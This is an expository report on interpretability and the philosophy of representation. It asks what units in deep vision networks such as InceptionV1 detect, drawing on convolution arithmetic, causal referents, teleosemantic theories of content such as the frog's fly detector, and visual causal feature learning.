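# What learned feature detectors in deep vision networks detect

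## Units, activations and the question of what they detect

A deep vision network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into a judgement about it, most often a score for each category on a fixed list. Each of its layers computes one grid of numbers from another, using weights learned from labelled photographs. Engineers decide how many layers there are and how they connect, but not what the parts in the middle respond to. Yet researchers who examine a trained network find that one part gives high values for curves, another for wheels and another for the heads of dogs. They usually call these parts a "curve detector", a "wheel detector" and a "dog-head detector". These names may be wrong, because a photograph of a dog's head also shows a snout, eyes and fur, and the part might be responding to any of those.

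### How a convolutional layer computes an activation

Much of the work on such detectors concerns convolutional networks, whose basic operation is simple enough to do by hand. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes to a Stanford course on computer vision, start from a filter (or kernel). This is a small block of weights, for instance 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 deep, where the depth matches the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. A last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero. With x for the values under the filter, w for the weights and b for the bias, the activation is

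$$a = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

A unit with a filter three pixels wide, weights of 1, 0 and −1, a bias of zero and a ReLU detects a drop in brightness from left to right. If the pixels have brightness 9, 9 and 2, the sum is 9 − 2 = 7, and the unit fires. For 9, 9 and 9 the sum is 0, and for 2, 9 and 9 it is −7, which the ReLU turns into 0. A bias of −5 would act as a threshold. A fall from 9 to 2 would still give an activation of 2, but a fall from 9 to 5 would give none. A shadow, the edge of a table and a printed stripe can all cause the same drop in brightness, and so the same activation.

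The network slides the filter across the image and repeats the sum at every position. The resulting grid of activations is one channel, and a layer has as many channels as it has filters. Using the same weights at every position keeps the number of parameters small. The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest has 96 filters, each applied at 55 × 55 positions. It has 34,944 parameters, but would need about 105.7 million if every position had its own weights. Because a channel applies the same test at every position, it is also reasonable to treat the whole channel as a single unit.

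A filter in the second layer works on the channels of the first as the first layer's filters work on red, green and blue. It covers a small width and height but always spans every channel, so a 3 × 3 filter above a layer of 20 channels has 180 weights. Activity in a channel at a given position raises the later unit's activation if the corresponding weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Many networks also have pooling layers, which keep only the maximum or the average of each small window. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the input.

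Stacking enlarges the region of the image that can influence a unit, which is the unit's receptive field. One 3 × 3 layer gives a field 3 pixels wide, two give 5, three give 7. Growth is faster where a filter moves in steps of more than one pixel, because every later layer then covers proportionally more ground. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r of the field for a stack of L layers, where layer l has filter width k and step length (stride) s:

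$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

By one count, the receptive field at the last layer grew from 195 pixels in a version of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, to 3,039 pixels in a 2016 network, far wider than the input images.

Nothing outside a unit's receptive field can alter its activation. Inside the field, central pixels influence the unit much more than pixels at the rim because they reach it by many more paths through the layers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) calculates this difference. In its simplest case, with filters two pixels wide, all weights equal to one and no ReLU, the number of paths follows the binomial coefficients. After ten layers, the central pixel has 252 paths to the unit and the outermost pixel has one. More generally, the paper finds that the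 region with real influence grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows linearly. A deep unit can therefore have a very large theoretical field but depend mostly on the middle of it.

### Patches and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops the sliding filter. The network cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model), and the network adds a position embedding, a second learned vector that marks where the patch was in the image.

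Attention then lets the patches exchange information. From the vector of each patch i the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of patch i with the key of every patch j, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses these to average the values:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

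Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and a small ordinary network then processes each patch's vector separately. The neurons in this network are the nearest equivalent of convolutional channels.

In a vision transformer, attention computes the weights between patches separately for each image, whereas a convolution's weights between neighbouring positions are fixed after training. Attention also lets patches at opposite corners of the image affect each other in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others stay local, much as early convolutions do. Geometry alone therefore rules out very little about what a unit responds to, because after the first attention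 step the cause of its activation may lie anywhere in the image.

### ImageNet and InceptionV1

Many of the best-known detectors come from one convolutional network trained on one dataset, ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted by noun. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the subset used in the field's annual contest, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images. The organisers entered each noun into several search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the object was in the picture. Each picture has one label. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to make the task more fine-grained, and the list has since included 120 breeds. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, find it unsurprising that a network trained on this task has many units devoted to dogs.

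Class labels only partly determine what a network's units detect. The label "Siberian husky" does not specify snouts, heads or fur, and training favours any property that helps to separate huskies from Eskimo dogs, which are another class. The classes are also often unclear. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15 to 21 per cent of the validation images show objects from more than one class. "Car wheel" and "sports car" are separate classes, for example, although sports cars have wheels. The class "tiger cat" mixes striped house cats with South American wild cats and tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the training images for this class, it assigned nearly a quarter of them to "tiger". So even the output unit for "tiger cat" does not correspond to a single kind of animal,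 and units in the middle of the network have no assigned labels.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which set the state of the art in the 2014 contest. The network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine modules numbered 3a to 5b. Each module runs filters 1, 3 and 5 pixels wide alongside a pooling path and stacks the resulting channels into one output. Researchers label a unit by its module and channel number, so 4b:409 is channel 409 of the 512 in module 4b. Receptive fields calculated from the paper's layer sizes are up to 91 pixels wide in module 3b, which contains the well-studied curve detectors, and up to 235 pixels wide in 4b. A unit in 4b can therefore depend on practically the whole image.

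### Vehicle and content

People who study these units usually speak of "features", a word they use both for the detectors and for what they detect. *Zoom In* states that "Features are connected by weights", where a feature is part of the network, but it also describes neurons for "dog related features, including heads", where a feature is part of a dog. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, collects such passages and finds the opposite balance in a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In that paper, a feature is mostly something in the image, such as a dog snout, but occasionally a direction inside the network. The glossary of *Zoom In* adds another sense, in which a feature is a function that assigns a number to every input.

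The essay's remedy is to distinguish vehicle from content, as philosophers of cognitive science do. The *vehicle* is the internal state that does the representing, such as the activation of a unit. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. This separates the question of whether a network represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things (content) from the question of whether it does so in one neuron or in a pattern spread over many (vehicle). Using "feature" for both the inner part and the outer property is misleading when the issue is whether the two match, because the shared word makes the match look guaranteed. For many other purposes the double use is probably fairly harmless, as one reader of the essay suggested, because in both senses a feature is one part of some larger whole.

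The rest of this report distinguishes detectors from what they detect. A *unit* is one neuron or one convolutional channel. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. It can do the same job as a single unit, and some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, are designed to find useful directions. A *detector* is a unit or direction described by what makes it fire. The term always refers to the unit or direction itself. The report uses "feature" only in fixed expressions such as "feature visualisation".

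### Causal referents

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discussed unit 4b:409, whose most activating photographs all contain dog heads. These photographs don't establish whether the unit detects a dog head, a snout (with a large receptive field), or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. More photographs of this kind would not help, because the three features occur together in ordinary pictures. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives a starker example: if the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell from them whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the two together. Olah looked at images optimised to activate unit 4b:409, saw a snout, eyes and fur in an overall arrangement, and concluded that the unit responds to something more like a head, though how much such images can prove is a separate question.

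Pictures that pull the three properties apart would be more telling. Each hypothesis about the unit makes a different prediction for them:

| Test image | Heads | Snouts | Head fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth plaster cast of a dog's head | high | high | low |
| Hairless snout alone on a plain background | low | high | low |
| Close-up of fur from a dog's forehead | low | low | high |

The *causal referent* of a detector is the property whose presence, when varied by itself, changes the detector's activation. Across ImageNet, the activation of 4b:409 presumably rises with heads, snouts and fur, and perhaps with lawns and leads as well. Only a property that still changes the activation when the others are held fixed counts as the referent. Olah and colleagues note that the field lacks clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object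 detector"; this definition provides it. The definition is still hard to apply in some cases. An experimenter can change the fur without changing the shape of the head, but can't remove the snout without changing the head, because the snout is part of it. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a given unit has exactly one referent, or any that a person could put into words.

"Dog head" is also ambiguous in a way the table doesn't show. It can have an *image-level* referent, which is a pattern of dark spots, edges and texture in the pixels, or a *world-level* referent, which is the object or surface that produced the pattern, in this case part of an animal. The plaster cast produces much of the pattern although no animal is present, and a dog can be present without producing the pattern if its face is turned away. A network receives only pixels, so two scenes that yield identical pixels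 must yield identical activations, and anything in the world affects a unit only through the image. Units may still detect things in the world, just as an optical smoke alarm detects smoke by reacting to scattered light inside a small chamber. Philosophical theories of content differ on when this step from the near cause to the distant one is legitimate.

Three questions about 4b:409 and units like it remain open at this stage. The first is whether the unit has a causal referent at all, and whether that referent stays the same on unfamiliar images and in a newly trained network. The second is what happens when parts and wholes are both learned. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 assembles its dog heads from eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, so a mistake about what the earlier units detect could carry over into the account of the later one. The third is which evidence, whether optimised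 images, altered photographs or edits to the network itself, could show that a proposed referent is the right one and not just something that always occurs with it.

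## What fixes what a detector detects

People who call unit 4b:409 a "dog-head detector" usually mean more than that dog heads cause it to fire. If it fired at a photograph of a fox, they would call that a false alarm. A list of causes can't distinguish false alarms from correct detections, because the fox caused the unit to fire just as a dog would. Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about what this distinction is based on, often using a frog as their example.

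### The frog's fly detector

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve cells in the frog's visual system that fire when a small dark object moves across the field of view. The frog then shoots out its tongue. It will also snap at a passing air-gun pellet, but in a pond the object is usually a fly, so it is natural to call the cells fly detectors. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists three plausible contents for the firing: that there is a fly at a certain place, that there is food there, or that there is a small dark moving thing there. When the cells fire in a pond, all three are usually true. When they fire at a pellet, only the third is true, so whether the frog has made a mistake depends on which content is the right one.

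Three relations might tie the cells to one of these contents. The loosest is covariation, which means that the property is more probable when the cells fire. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that this is a weak requirement. A person's heart rate, for example, covaries with excitement. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one covaries with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with an element of some texture. By this standard, it represents all three. The frog's cells likewise covary with flies, food and small dark moving things.

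Causal referents depend on causation, which is different from covariation. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, imagines a frog whose cells fire at patches of light on the ground, where prey tends to land a moment later. The firing covaries with prey, but the prey doesn't cause it.

The third relation is function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the usual account, on which the function of a biological part is the effect for which selection favoured parts of that kind. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A function therefore sets a standard that a part can fail to meet, which neither covariation nor causation does.

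### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the difficulty for causal accounts in 1984. A made-up unit can illustrate it. The unit fires at 95 out of 100 photographs of dogs and 10 out of 100 photographs of foxes, mostly foxes seen from the side in poor light. Its discoverers call it the "dog" unit.

1. The content of a detector is whatever causes it to fire.
2. A detector is in error when it fires and its content is absent.
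3. Some foxes cause this unit to fire.
4. By 1 and 3, the unit's content is "dog or fox of that sort", and not "dog".
5. When such a fox makes the unit fire, its content is present, so by 2 there is no error.
6. The same reasoning covers wolves, plush toys and anything else that sets the unit off, so no firing can ever be an error.

If the detector's content is "dog", 10 of its 105 firings are false, but if the content is "dog or fox of that sort", none are. Widening the content just enough to cover each new false alarm would make that firing true as well.

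The puzzle doesn't depend on the "or". Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, observe that it also arises for the frog if the rival to "fly" is simply "dark object". For the unit, the rival could be "animal with a pointed muzzle and upright ears". They distinguish this puzzle from the problem of near and far causes (why the content should be the dog and not the light it reflects). They also separate the question of what gives a state a certain content from the question of what would count as evidence that it has that content.

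One response, which is right for a causal referent, is to accept the wide content. If muzzles and ears raise the activation whatever animal they are on, they are the referent, including when the animal is a fox. But then the term "false alarm" has no meaning when applied to the unit.

There is also a reason to expect detectors that really do make errors. Roche and Sober compare two imaginary frogs. The safe frog has one state for "fly or pellet", is never wrong, and eats both. The risky frog has separate states for flies and for pellets and sometimes confuses them. Let flies and pellets turn up with probabilities s_f and s_p, let a fly bring a benefit b and a pellet a cost c, and let e_f and e_p be the chances that the risky frog mistakes a fly for a pellet and a pellet for a fly. The risky frog loses some flies but avoids some pellets, and it does better overall when

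$$c\, s_p (1 - e_p) > b\, s_f\, e_f$$

With s_f = 1/8, s_p = 5/8, b = 2 and c = 80, a frog that confuses flies and pellets half the time gets 25 on the left and 0.125 on the right. Although it is often wrong, it is far better off because it can treat the two differently. Training a classifier creates a similar pressure, because a unit for "dog or fox" would never be wrong but wouldn't help tell a dog from a fox.

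### Five accounts of error

In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed that a learning period fixes what an inner state represents. A teacher trains the learner until the state responds to real dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys, and after training, any response to something else is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two objections from Fodor. First, there is no principled way to say when learning has finished. Second, a fox that triggers the state just after training would also have triggered it just before training ended, so the learner might equally well have learned "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs doesn't help, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning without assuming it.

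Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He recognised a problem with this, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer the bacteria down into the oxygen-free mud they need to survive, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Perhaps the magnets then misindicate oxygen-free mud, or perhaps they correctly indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Selection favoured them for indicating oxygen-free mud, which they did by indicating magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske answered that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing have states with determinate contents, but this seems to imply that no innate perceptual system can make errors.

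Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, doesn't appeal to functions or history. On this theory, a state means "dog" if there is a law that dogs cause it, every other cause works only because that law holds, and the law doesn't depend on the other causes. For example, foxes set off the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would set it off even if foxes didn't. The dependence has to hold at a single time, so breaking the link with dogs would immediately break the link with foxes.

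The weak point is the claim that every other cause of the state depends on dogs causing it. A microelectrode can make a nerve cell fire whether or not dogs do. The claim also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart, such as jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once lumped together as jade. If either mineral stopped triggering a person's "jade" state, the other would stop too, so neither link is the basic one. Critics also ask what mechanism could produce the dependence, other than the state already meaning "dog".

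Ruth Millikan returns to functions, but focuses on those of the systems that use the states. In her terms, the frog's visual system is a producer, and the mechanism that launches the tongue is a consumer. The state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the usual way when the response helped ancestral frogs. That job was to feed the frog, so the content is "frog food", and responding to the pellet is an error. The content is also not a pattern of light on the retina, because such patterns did not feed the frogs.

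The standard objection is that the consumer's needs are too specific. An infected fly would not have helped, nor would a fly with a crow beside it, so the content may have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the producer must also be sensitive to whatever the content includes, but critics dispute whether this helps. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* raises a related problem using the nerve cells that steer dragonflies towards prey. Even if the consumer's job is to catch a mosquito, the insect's being nutritious, small and free of poison all help explain past success, and Millikan's rule doesn't determine which of these properties the cells represent.

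Karen Neander disagrees with Millikan about the frog. She argues that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet isn't malfunctioning, because its visual system is doing what selection shaped it to do. The cells therefore represent the visible feature they respond to, a small dark moving thing. But the visual system also responds to the pattern of light on the retina, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the cells represent that pattern instead. Bergman, following Manolo Martínez, explains that Neander favours content that is more likely to be true when the cells fire, while Millikan favours content that is more useful to the frog when it is true.

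Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across varying inputs and conditions, and that evolution, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has stabilised. Deliberate design can also supply a task function, although that relies on the designer's own thoughts. An inner state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its tasks. A correlation with flies explains the frog's success more directly than a correlation with small black things, which explains it only if one adds that small black things are often nutritious.

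On Shea's theory, the frog represents something "flyish" at a particular place, and Shea accepts that no fact makes the content "flying insect" rather than "flying nutritious object". By Artiga's standard this is a defect, because a theory should assign a single content where science and common sense do. Shea also grants that if causal explanation depends on the investigator's interests, content does too.

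### A unit shaped by gradient descent

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), raises the same question for artificial networks: whether an internal vector's content depends on its inputs, its effects on the output, the training examples or its relations to other vectors. An obvious way to apply the functional theories to these networks is to treat training as selection and later layers as the consumer. How well this fits depends on how training works.

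During training the network classifies a batch of photographs, and a number called the loss, L, measures how wrong its scores are. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single unit with activation a, inputs x_i and incoming weights w_i, the quantities that decide the change are, whenever the unit is firing,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_k v_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}$$

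Here v_k is the weight from this unit to unit k in the next layer, and z_k is that unit's sum before its ReLU. If the unit outputs zero, its incoming weights don't change. The second equation supports the comparison with consumers, because the pressure on a middle unit comes entirely through the units that use its activation, not directly from a label such as "dog".

The comparison with natural selection is looser, because gradient descent adjusts one network and doesn't choose among rivals that reproduce. A theory that ties functions to differences in reproduction would therefore assign no function to a trained unit. Shea's account also includes learning from feedback, and he explicitly applies it to networks, where training replaces weights that tend to give wrong answers and stabilises those that give right ones.

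Shea's example is ALCOVE, a small network from 1992 that, in his version, sorts objects into two boxes. Its input nodes respond to visible features, each hidden node responds to one familiar object, and its output nodes respond to categories A and B. When a hidden node fires, it is more likely that certain input nodes are active, that the object has certain features, that it is one particular object, that it belongs to category A, and that it will end up in box A. Shea takes the hidden node to represent the particular object, because the sequence from features to object to category explains how the network sorts. If both the hidden and output layers represented category A, the explanation would leave out a step.

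He also offers a practical test, which is to find the correlation that would most improve performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. The test is inconclusive for the hidden nodes. Confusing two objects in the same category doesn't harm performance, so strengthening the correlation with the object helps as much as strengthening the correlation with the category. Deciding between them requires the explanation of the whole process.

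Suppose the hypothetical "dog" unit is in a network trained on images of dogs and foxes with separate labels, and the unit actually responds to pointed muzzles and upright ears.

Dretske's learning period works better here in one respect, because training ends when engineers freeze the weights, unless someone trains the network further. But Fodor's other objection becomes stronger, because the training images included foxes, and some of them made the unit fire throughout training and afterward.

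Asymmetric dependence at least suggests an experiment, although editing weights is only a rough stand-in for breaking a law. An engineer could change the unit's weights until dogs no longer made it fire, then check whether foxes still did. Because the unit responds to features that dogs and foxes share, most such edits would remove both responses, as with jadeite and nephrite. An engineer can also set the unit's activation directly, much as a microelectrode can trigger a nerve cell.

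On Millikan's account, the unit's content depends on the conditions in which its activation helped whatever consumes it, here the later layers, do its job. In training, that job was to give the right class a high score, so the activation helped when the picture was labelled as some dog breed. This suggests the content "dog", or perhaps "picture that an annotator labelled as a dog", which would count wrongly labelled pictures as successes. The unit also has more than one consumer, since the same activation might raise the scores for twenty breeds and lower the score for a cat. Shea drops the idea that a consumer fixes content, partly because systems with many interacting parts rarely have just one consumer.

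On Neander's approach, the unit's content would be "pointed muzzle and upright ears", or some similar pattern, so the unit makes no error when it fires in response to a fox. If the network then labels the fox a husky, the mistake lies in how later layers combine this activation with others.

On Shea's account, the answer depends on the rest of the network. If stopping the unit from responding to foxes would improve the network's accuracy, that is evidence for "dog". If later layers already correct for foxes, for instance with a unit that responds to bushy tails, then correlating more tightly with dogs would not improve accuracy, and "dog-like face" is at least as good an answer. This seems the most useful of the five proposals for vision networks, because it fits how training works and makes much of the question testable by experiment.

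According to all the theories based on past selection or learning, two physically identical systems can differ in content if their histories differ. A network whose weights matched those of a trained network by chance would give the same result in every experiment, yet on these theories its units would have no functions. A trained network could also contain a unit that fires reliably for wheels but never helped to lower the loss, and that unit would not have the function of detecting wheels. Experiments on a finished network can establish what causes a unit to fire and what its firing causes, but researchers also need evidence about training to show that the unit has a function.

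### Information, usability and use

Some disagreements about what a unit represents arise because people use "represents" in different senses. Baker and colleagues sort these senses into three levels, which they don't rank from worse to better. At the first level, a state represents anything about which it carries information. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a usable format, for example one that a simple weighted sum can read out. At the third, the system must use the state, so that changing it changes later processing or behaviour.

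Their example is the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. If it responded in just the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces, then at the level of information it would represent "face or face-like object" and make no error. This is the conclusion of the disjunction problem, but at this level it is not a problem. A researcher who adds that the region's task is to recognise other people could say that it misrepresents the outlets. But the researcher has supplied that task, and nothing at the second level determines which task is right. Evidence of use comes from interventions. Stimulating the area produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition.

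The usual evidence about a unit in a vision network falls under the same headings. Dataset examples show what information the unit carries. A linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to read some property from a layer, tests whether the information is in a usable format, but it can't show that the network uses it. Baker and colleagues cite a convolutional network trained only to categorise objects. A linear probe could read an object's pose from the network's middle layers, although the category doesn't depend on pose. Ablation tests whether the network uses the information, and each later layer can count as a user of the one before.

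Even clear evidence of how a detector's response is used does not fully settle its content. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's response to moving dark spots guides its hunting, but they still disagree about whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object". Interventions must also distinguish the proposed content from properties that accompany it. Williams and colleagues report Jacqueline Harding's argument that one established technique fails to do this. The technique removes from a layer whatever a linear probe can use to read a chosen property.

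### Names and indeterminate content

Someone still has to choose the word for what the unit detects. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, examines network dissection, a method that compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions labelled by a second program. David Bau and colleagues used this method to find a unit for "airplane" in a network trained to classify scenes such as hangars and airfields. Räz argues that it takes human interpretation to say the network has learned the concept "airplane". The second program has a fixed list of names, and the best match may still be wrong.

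People can ignore the list and look at the regions, but one region fits many descriptions. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with W. V. O. Quine's thesis that reference is indeterminate. Quine imagined a linguist who hears an unknown word whenever a rabbit runs past, and who can't tell from this whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". It is similarly hard to tell whether a detector responds to dog heads or to snouts. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and building artificial datasets that label parts and textures as well as objects. He doesn't expect either to give absolute confirmation.

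Part of this uncertainty is ordinary ignorance. Pictures of shiny tubes that aren't planes would help to decide what the "airplane" unit responds to. In other cases there may be no answer to find. Bergman defends this view for simple creatures and calls it "indeterminacy realism". Vague words such as "bald" are meaningful even though nothing settles their borderline cases. He adds that experts disagree about which content a correct theory should give the frog's cells, and he thinks the best explanation is that no single content is correct. Artiga objects that the indeterminacy would spread to many human perceptual states to which cognitive science gives definite contents. Bergman's reply concerns beliefs and other states that take part in inference. He argues that even a simple functional theory can make their contents determinate.

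A unit in the middle of a vision network is more like the frog's cells than like a belief, so we should expect some indeterminacy in what it represents. Perhaps nothing determines whether 4b:409 represents dog heads or things shaped like dog heads, but experiments can still rule out that it represents fur texture. Similarly, Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs that resembled worms only in general shape and movement. If those results are right, they settle a good deal about what triggers the hunting, but not whether the frog represents the cardboard as food.

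## Patterns in the image and objects in the world

When a dog's head makes unit 4b:409 fire, a camera records light from the head as pixels, and the network turns the pixels into an activation. The head, the light and the pattern in the pixels all cause the activation, so the definition of a causal referent could pick out any of them. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between nearer and more distant causes the distality problem. Unlike the candidates in the disjunction problem, each of these causes the next.

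Statistics alone seem unable to settle whether a unit detects a pattern in the image or an object in the world. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines theories on which a state's content depends only on the probabilities linking the state to its causes. On one of these theories, the content is the cause that makes the state most probable. Suppose a unit fires when, and only when, a certain pattern appears in the pixels, and 80 per cent of dog photographs contain that pattern. The probability of firing is 1 given the pattern and 0.8 given a dog, so the content of its firing is the pattern. This theory will always select the nearer cause in a chain of this kind, because the nearer cause "screens off" the farther one. Once the pattern is present, whether a dog produced it makes no difference to the probability of firing.

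A second theory reverses the conditional probability, so that a state's content is whatever is most probable given that the state has occurred. If dogs account for 90 per cent of the firings, and the pattern comes in thousands of slightly different versions that each account for less than 1 per cent, the dog is more probable than any single version. But the versions taken together have a probability of 1. The theory also fails to solve the disjunction problem, since "dog or fox" is at least as probable as "dog". Roche and Sober check eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none solves both problems.

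### What changing the pixels can settle

For a trained network, the difference between near and far causes can be made exact. Let S be the scene (the objects, the lighting and the position of the camera), g the process that turns a scene into an image I, and f the network's fixed computation up to the unit:

$$a = f(I), \qquad I = g(S)$$

To find out whether a pattern in the pixels causes the unit to fire, an experimenter can take any image, alter the pixels and run the network again. The result depends only on f. It is the same whether the image came from a camera or a drawing program, and it holds wherever anyone uses the network. The effect of an object is an average over all the images that scenes containing the object produce:

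$$E[a \mid do(\text{object})] = \sum_I P(I \mid do(\text{object}))\, f(I)$$

Here "do" means that someone puts the object in the scene instead of waiting for it to appear. The weights determine f exactly, but the probabilities depend on cameras, lighting and where people take photographs, so they can change even when the weights don't. For example, a unit that responds to a certain shade and grain of green would detect grass in photographs of the countryside and artificial turf in photographs of sports halls, although its image-level referent is the same in both. A claim about a world-level referent therefore needs to specify the range of scenes it covers.

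### Visual causes as classes of images

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) precisely define an image-level cause. Their theory covers any behaviour that depends on an image, such as whether a nerve cell fires above some threshold. They treat the pixels as micro-variables. A property such as "contains a horizontal bar" is a macro-variable, a function of the pixels that has the same value for many different images.

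The pixels constitute the macro-variable, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it. Causation requires at least some possibility of changing one thing without the other, and nobody can add a horizontal bar to an image without changing any pixels. So the pixels and the bar are one cause of the activation, described at two levels of detail, and not two successive causes.

Chalupka and colleagues sort images into classes in two ways, both based on how probable a given behaviour is after each image. The *observational partition* groups images for which this probability is the same when the images arise naturally. The *causal partition* groups images for which it is the same when an experimenter sets the pixels and changes nothing else. The *visual cause* of the behaviour is the macro-variable that records an image's causal class.

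In their example, two hidden coins determine the content of small black-and-white images. If the first coin lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if the second does, it has a horizontal bar. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. So does heads on the first coin, but by a route that bypasses the image. Suppose the behaviour has a starting probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.5, and heads on the first coin adds 0.3:

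| Image contains | Probability when the image arises naturally | Probability when an experimenter sets the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.90 | 0.75 |

When the experimenter chooses the image, it carries no information about the first coin, so each value in the last column is an average over heads and tails. This average is (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25 without a horizontal bar and (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75 with one. The images therefore fall into four classes under observation but only two under experiment, because drawing a vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, even though observing one is good evidence that the behaviour will follow.

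The paper's causal coarsening theorem generalises this result. In almost all systems of this kind, the causal partition merges observational classes but never splits one. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. If the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4, for example, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would share an observational class because both would have an observed probability of 0.5, but an experiment would give 0.3 for the first kind and 0.7 for the second.

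A unit in a vision network is simpler in one way, because a hidden coin can affect it only through the image. The two partitions are therefore identical for whole images. Strictly speaking, the visual cause of a unit's activation is any variable that tracks the activation itself, so all the images that produce an activation of 7 form one class. This definition is exact but doesn't explain what the unit detects. It is hard to find a shorter description of the classes that doesn't confuse causes with their correlates. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on one macro-variable as a change to the image that leaves the other macro-variables at their old values, and they accept that this is sometimes impossible.

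### A texture contrast that often marks a boundary

Some units in InceptionV1 respond to a pattern in the image that can indicate the boundary of an object. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in module 3a that fire where fine detail meets a smooth or blurred area. ("Frequency" here means spatial frequency, a measure of how rapidly brightness varies across an image.) The photographs that most activate unit 3a:136 include the latticework of a microphone and the head feathers of a hummingbird, both in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues suggest that these units are one of several rough ways to find object boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus. But the units also fire where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark.

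To separate texture contrast from objects, the researchers made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector fired for a limited range of orientations, even though the images contained no objects. The weights are consistent with this result. In the layer below, one group of units responds to fine textures and another to coarse ones. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side of its receptive field and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the coarse-texture group.

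In the image, the units therefore represent a change of spatial frequency in a particular direction. Whether they also represent boundaries depends partly on how later layers use their output. Of the twenty units in the next module that receive the strongest weights from this family, eight help to detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, also takes input from detectors of edges and colour contrasts, and it responds in much the same way whichever side has the fine detail. A theory such as Millikan's, in which a signal's meaning depends on how its consumers use it, could say that the activation means "boundary" for these eight units. That reading fits less well for the other consumers, which include detectors of textures, bumps and curves.

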